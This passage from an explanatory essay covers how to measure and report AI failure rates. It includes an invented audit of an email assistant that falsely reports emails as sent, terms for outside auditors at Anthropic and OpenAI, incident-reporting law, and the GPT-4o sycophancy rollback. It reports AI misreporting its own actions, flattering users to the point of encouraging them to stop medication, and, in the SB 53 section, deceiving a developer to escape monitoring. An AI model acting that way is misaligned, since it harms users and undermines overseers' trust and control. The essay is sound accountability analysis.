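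A developer that wants to monitor failures continuously needs a test designed for continuous monitoring, such as the betting test that Dai and colleagues used on vaccine reports. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) uses a similar test in a proposed process for approving drugs. The analyst starts a running measure of the evidence at 1. After each observation, the analyst divides the measure by 1 + θ(e − 1), where θ is the baseline rate and e is about 2.718, and also multiplies it by e if an event occurred.

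Suppose the email assistant's acceptable failure rate is 0.5%. Each successful session multiplies the measure by about 0.991, and each failure multiplies it by about 2.7. As in the betting test, the threshold sets the risk of a false alarm, and a threshold of 20 keeps that risk to at most 5%.

If three batches of 1,000 sessions contain 9, 11 and 10 failures, the measure rises to about 1.6, then 18, then 76. The developer can raise the alarm during the third batch. However, this version of the test detects only large increases well. The measure tends to grow only if the true rate is above about 0.86%, so the developer would usually miss a rise to 0.7%. The guarantee also assumes that sessions are independent.

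### When to combine years, customers or versions

Combining small samples can reveal a difference that none of them shows alone. Three tails in four coin tosses mean little, but 30 in 40 are more than three standard deviations above the expected 20. In *Moultrie v. Martin* (1982), a challenge to the selection of grand jurors, the 1977 data alone were too sparse to support even a weak inference of discrimination, so the Fourth Circuit considered the whole period from 1971 to 1977. In *Castaneda*, the Supreme Court used 11 years of data but also checked the two and a half years under the judge who had overseen the disputed selection. The shortfall in that period was still more than 12 standard deviations.

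The Boston plaintiffs combined eight years of drug tests, although the disparity was statistically significant in only three of those years individually. The department objected that many of the same people had taken the test every year, so the results weren't independent. The First Circuit didn't decide how much this mattered, because the department had barely developed the argument. The design effect gives a rough answer. With at most eight tests per person, it can't exceed 8, even if everyone got the same result every year. Dividing the combined disparity of 7.14 standard deviations by √8 still leaves about 2.5. The real correlation must have been lower than this worst case, so repeat testing probably couldn't have explained the disparity.

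Combining data can also hide where a problem is. The majority in the Wal-Mart case rejected regional averages partly because a few stores could have produced them. Suppose four business customers each have 6,000 sessions with an old version of the email assistant and 6,000 with a new one. The table shows false reports under the old version and two possible results for the new one.

| Customer | Old version | New version, shared problem | New version, one customer's problem |
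|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| D | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 24 | 48 | 48 |

The total doubles in both cases, a difference of 2.8 standard deviations. If all the customers share the problem, each one's increase is only 1.4 standard deviations and would look like chance in a separate analysis. If the problem affects only customer D, readers of the combined rate would wrongly conclude that everyone's assistant has become worse. The investigator should publish both the total and each customer's results. With many customers, a mixed model can estimate both the average increase and how much it varies between them.

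Whether to combine data from different versions of an AI system depends on what the versions share. If three versions use the same code to confirm that an email has gone out, it makes sense to combine their data when investigating false confirmations. A version with new code for this needs a separate count, even if the product's name hasn't changed.

Anyone who combines data should do so consistently. The Boston plaintiffs combined eight years of drug tests to show a disparity, then argued that the department had to justify more than a dozen versions of the test separately. The First Circuit refused to let them treat the tests as one practice when showing the disparity and as many when demanding a justification. Likewise, a developer shouldn't combine every version of its model to advertise a low failure rate, then treat the version in a viral report as a separate product.

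## Stating the finding and deciding what to do

A written finding should tell readers what the investigators counted, where they looked and who controlled the data. Suppose an auditor checks the complaint that the email assistant has made more false reports since its March update. In the first half of March, the company moved half its consumer accounts to the new version, and the first screenshot went viral on March 16. The finding fits in eight lines:

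| Item | In the invented audit |
|---|---|
| Behavior | The assistant tells the user it has sent an email, but no message leaves the account within ten minutes |
| Population | Email requests from consumer accounts |
| Period | March 2 to 15, before the first viral post |
| Rate | 100 false reports in a random sample of 20,000 requests to the new version, or 0.50% (95% interval 0.41% to 0.61%) |
| Comparator | The previous version in the same two weeks: 50 in 20,000, or 0.25% (0.19% to 0.33%) |
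| Adjustments | None for the mix of users, because the company's records show that it assigned the versions at random |
| Not tested | Business accounts, which make 30% of email requests, and any loss that the conversation doesn't mention |
| Access | The company ran the auditor's sampling script and removed names. It could redact trade secrets but redacted nothing |

Investigators are most likely to leave out the last two lines. Without the first of them, readers may assume that business accounts are fine when nobody has checked them, and without the second, they can't tell whether the company picked the conversations itself.

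### The same finding written three ways

An overstated version would be "The company's AI lies to its users about their email, and the March update made it twice as dishonest." A mail log can't show an intention to deceive, and the new version made no false report in 199 of every 200 requests. "Twice" matches the best estimate, but the data fit anything from 1.4 to 2.8 times. The exaggeration also lets the company rebut the word "lies" without discussing the 0.50% rate of false reports.

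This version would be too vague: "Some users may experience occasional inaccuracies in email confirmations following recent changes." It is true whether the assistant fails once in ten requests or once in a billion, so no later measurement could contradict it, and nobody could use it to decide whether to withdraw the update.

A defensible version would read, "From March 2 to 15, the updated assistant falsely told users it had sent an email in response to 0.50% of email requests from consumer accounts, compared with 0.25% for the previous version. If the company assigned the versions at random, as its records indicate, the update caused the increase. The audit did not cover business accounts."

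Another team with the same logs could check each part of this finding and might prove it wrong. The finding is also rightly cautious about how the company assigned the versions, because the auditor had to rely on the company's own records for that. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap, which is about four standard errors. A manager would also want to know the size of the problem. At seven million consumer requests a week, moving everyone to the new version would add about 17,500 false reports a week, with a 95% interval of roughly 9,000 to 26,000.

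### What to do with the original story

The screenshot that started the investigation can still show readers how the failure happens, as long as the report also explains how typical the case is. Suppose the user had asked the assistant to email a job application. The mail server was slow, so the assistant stopped waiting and told her the email had been sent, and she missed the deadline.

In the sample, 81 of the new version's 100 false reports followed the sequence in her screenshot, compared with 31 of the old version's 50. Each version had 19 false reports of other kinds, so the whole increase came from that sequence. But a loss as serious as hers came up in only two of the 100 conversations. The report should therefore say that her case had a typical cause but an unusually serious outcome. Otherwise, readers who remember the lost job may think that one request in 200 ends that way.

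If only four of the 100 had followed her sequence, her story would be a poor illustration. The auditor should then pick a case at random from the most common sequence, even if that case is duller.

### What developers can do with their own records

The developer can fill in most of the template without anyone's permission, but it also has the most to lose from the answer. It can lower the rate without falsifying anything, for example by including conversations unrelated to email in the denominator.

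A developer that wants outsiders to believe its figures should fix the definition and the denominator in advance and let people outside the product team do the counting. It should also save the relevant logs as soon as a credible report arrives, because it may otherwise delete them on its normal schedule.

### What auditors can see at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside auditors have less reason to favor the company, but they depend on it for access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish all its safety information because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Anthropic is instead giving outside evaluators deep access and letting them publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team works in Anthropic's offices, with access similar to what the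 company's own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic can't veto the findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them.

The earlier terms were much tighter. For METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's reasoning using only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication. Anthropic made no redactions.

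Anthropic did use its redaction rights under the newer terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that they are taking a lot on trust, because METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

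OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, 2026, and named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of them published their terms in detail, Apollo in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz quotes further conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

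| Arrangement | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access like that of the company's risk teams | Redactions in predefined categories, but no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
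| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected evaluations | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This rule matters little for a failure rate calculated from logs but more for explaining a failure, because employees often know which recent change to suspect.

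In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", and critics say the company has fallen short. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. The critics are right about the promise, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

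The scope of the OpenAI pilots limits someone investigating a viral report more than the missing Slack access does. The pilots focus on models during training and internal use, so they wouldn't necessarily let an auditor sample ordinary users' conversations. An auditor with access to the model alone could also miss the email fault, because it arose when the assistant stopped waiting for the mail server. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face made a similar point about agents, according to EconoTimes. A proposal METR published in July 2026 is closer to what such an auditor needs. It covers the questions outside investigators should answer after an agent violates people's intentions, and the access they might require.

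The timing of publication can also cause conflict. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security hole that others could exploit. But if the problem is false email reports, a delay mainly leaves users unaware that they should check their sent mail.

Auditors can't get everything they want in these terms, but they can publish them. Transluce has promised to report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Every audit should include that information in the access line of its finding.

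### What regulators can demand

A regulator with subpoena power doesn't have to negotiate for access. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) describes 50 pages of demands to each company, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On October 26 the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

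The FTC can investigate practices that may be unfair or deceptive, so it is well suited to following up viral reports that contradict a company's public statements. If a help page promises that an agent asks before deleting live data, the FTC can use the company's logs to find out how often the agent didn't ask. But a demand for documents about incidents may produce thousands of pages without a failure rate, so the agency should also ask for the number of failures, the number of opportunities for failure, and the definition used to count them.

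Compulsory investigations are expensive, and officials may choose their targets for the wrong reasons. Anthropic said the probe could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, and warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. The FTC says it will send demands to more companies. Asking each of them the same questions would reduce the risk of bias and provide a basis for comparison.

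Some laws require developers to report incidents without waiting for a subpoena, but the thresholds are high. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers must report an incident if their system is reasonably likely to have caused it, and they normally have up to 15 days to do so. However, a 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations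 belong to this group.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The law defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

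Fifty thousand false email reports a week would usually fall below all these thresholds. Even when an incident qualifies, the developer reports a single case without a denominator, which the public incident databases also lack.

### Who should have to show what

Under *McDonnell Douglas* and *Teamsters*, the party with less information makes an initial case, and the employer then has to respond. A similar sequence could work for AI:

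1. The critic presents credible reports, with full logs or shared links, plus a disparity or a rough rate. For example, the failure might occur in 12 of 200 reruns, or one group might file more of the reports than over-reporting could plausibly explain.
2. The developer answers with data, including the denominator.
3. The critic can test that answer, perhaps by asking an auditor to draw a new sample or by proposing a better comparator.

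The second step requires more than US courts require of an employer in an individual case, where the employer at first only has to state a legitimate reason. But a user with a screenshot can't obtain internal records, as a rejected applicant who sues usually can before trial.

If a developer refuses to answer, customers and regulators can reasonably act on the critic's estimate. The refusal doesn't prove the estimate correct, since the developer may have a legal or privacy reason to withhold data, but the developer can't then fairly complain that the estimate is rough.

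One objection is cost. Large developers could keep costs low by using software to compare conversations with mail logs, so that people read only the cases where no message was sent. A three-person startup may not have the logs or the staff, so the duty should grow with the number of users, and one answer should cover every complaint about the same behavior in the same version.

Critics could also abuse the system. A competitor could run 12,000 prompts, collect 12 authentic failures and post them all at once. Requiring critics to disclose how many attempts they made would expose this, because 12 failures in 12,000 attempts is a much lower rate than 12 in 200. A critic could still lie about the number, so the developer needs a chance to rerun the prompts.

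Trade secrets are a weak reason to withhold a failure rate for a product that millions of people already use. The company can publish the percentage and its uncertainty interval without revealing how many customers it has, and an auditor can check the rest in private. The objection is stronger when the evidence concerns how a company builds its models, as in METR's redacted report.

A duty to answer with data could also tempt developers to keep less of it. US employers face the same temptation, and federal rules require them to keep hiring records for at least a year. An equivalent rule for AI conversations would be harder to design because the records contain private information about users. Developers could keep counts of failures for longer than they keep full transcripts.

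### Acting before the evidence is complete

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) recounts that users soon complained that the model was sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with almost anything. It encouraged some users to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI had withdrawn the update by April 29, about a week after releasing it.

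OpenAI later explained that its standard tests had looked good and that users in small trials had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company's launch checks didn't test for sycophancy, and it went ahead with the release. User approval was a particularly poor safeguard against sycophancy because people often enjoy flattery.

Nobody outside the company knew how often the model behaved this way, but OpenAI was right not to wait for a precise rate. The complaints came from many kinds of users, the possible harm included people abandoning medical treatment, and the company could restore the old version within days.

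The same reasoning can justify acting on one authentic case. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a lethal dose of a common painkiller is safe. The developer thinks this was probably a fluke, but sees a 10% chance that the same error occurs in one of every ten million conversations. With a billion conversations a week, the expected number of dangerous answers is 0.1 × 100, or ten a week. Over a three-week investigation, that adds up to about 30 more. Blocking answers about that drug's dosage in the meantime is clearly sensible. If the error were a misspelled drug name, the developer could accept the expected 30 misspellings and leave the answers unblocked.

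The opposing worry is that outrage will set policy. Precautions can also hurt people, such as a parent who needs a correct dosage at three in the morning and gets a refusal. Outrage also tends to focus on problems that make good posts. Dai and colleagues point out that reports of sycophancy spread easily because the problem seemed to affect everyone and produced funny or alarming screenshots. Around the same time, Reddit threads described severe mental health crises in which ChatGPT appeared to feed users' "spiritual delusions". No comparable intervention followed, partly because these cases developed over weeks and there was no single update to reverse.

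Emergency measures should be narrow and should expire unless the data support keeping them. One authentic case of a chatbot giving a wrong dose may be enough to justify blocking its dosage answers for a month. A permanent restriction needs evidence of how often the chatbot gets doses wrong and how often people benefit from asking.

### Deciding in advance what will trigger action

OpenAI reacted to GPT-4o's sycophancy because enough people happened to post about it at once. Dai and colleagues propose a more dependable process, which they call aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular AI system report their experiences, an administrator analyzes the reports together over time, and certain results lead to specified actions.

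| System | Result that leads to action | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines, through the existing US reporting system, VAERS | Reports of a side effect exceed the usual frequency | Investigate further and notify those affected |
| AI that takes notes for a hospital's doctors | A clinically important pattern, such as errors with drugs taken on a schedule | Tell the developer and warn the doctors |
| ChatGPT, as a speculative example | Widespread dangerous behavior, such as severe sycophancy | Restore the earlier version and review the internal tests |

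Collecting complaints isn't enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau runs a public database that passes each complaint to the company, which must respond. Academics who studied the complaints together found troubling trends, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that came from analyzing them. They think this is because the database is designed to resolve cases one by one, whereas officials monitor VAERS, the US vaccine safety reporting system, for patterns.

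What can be done about a finding also depends on who runs the reporting system. A developer can combine reports with its own records and fix the problem directly, but it can also ignore the result. An outside body can apply public or legal pressure but may know little beyond the reports themselves. A hospital that buys an AI product falls in between, because it can change how its doctors use the product and press the developer to fix it.

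A condition such as "widespread dangerous behavior" is too open to dispute. The administrator should choose a number before complaints arrive, so that neither the company nor its critics can change the threshold in response to them. For the email assistant, the rule might be to start an investigation within two days if verified reports reach five times their usual weekly number, and to restore the old version if the logs then show a failure rate above 0.4%.

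Reports alone should trigger only the investigation, because a news story or an organized campaign can easily multiply their number by five. The rollback should depend on the measured rate, except when the possible harm is severe enough to justify acting on a single authentic case.
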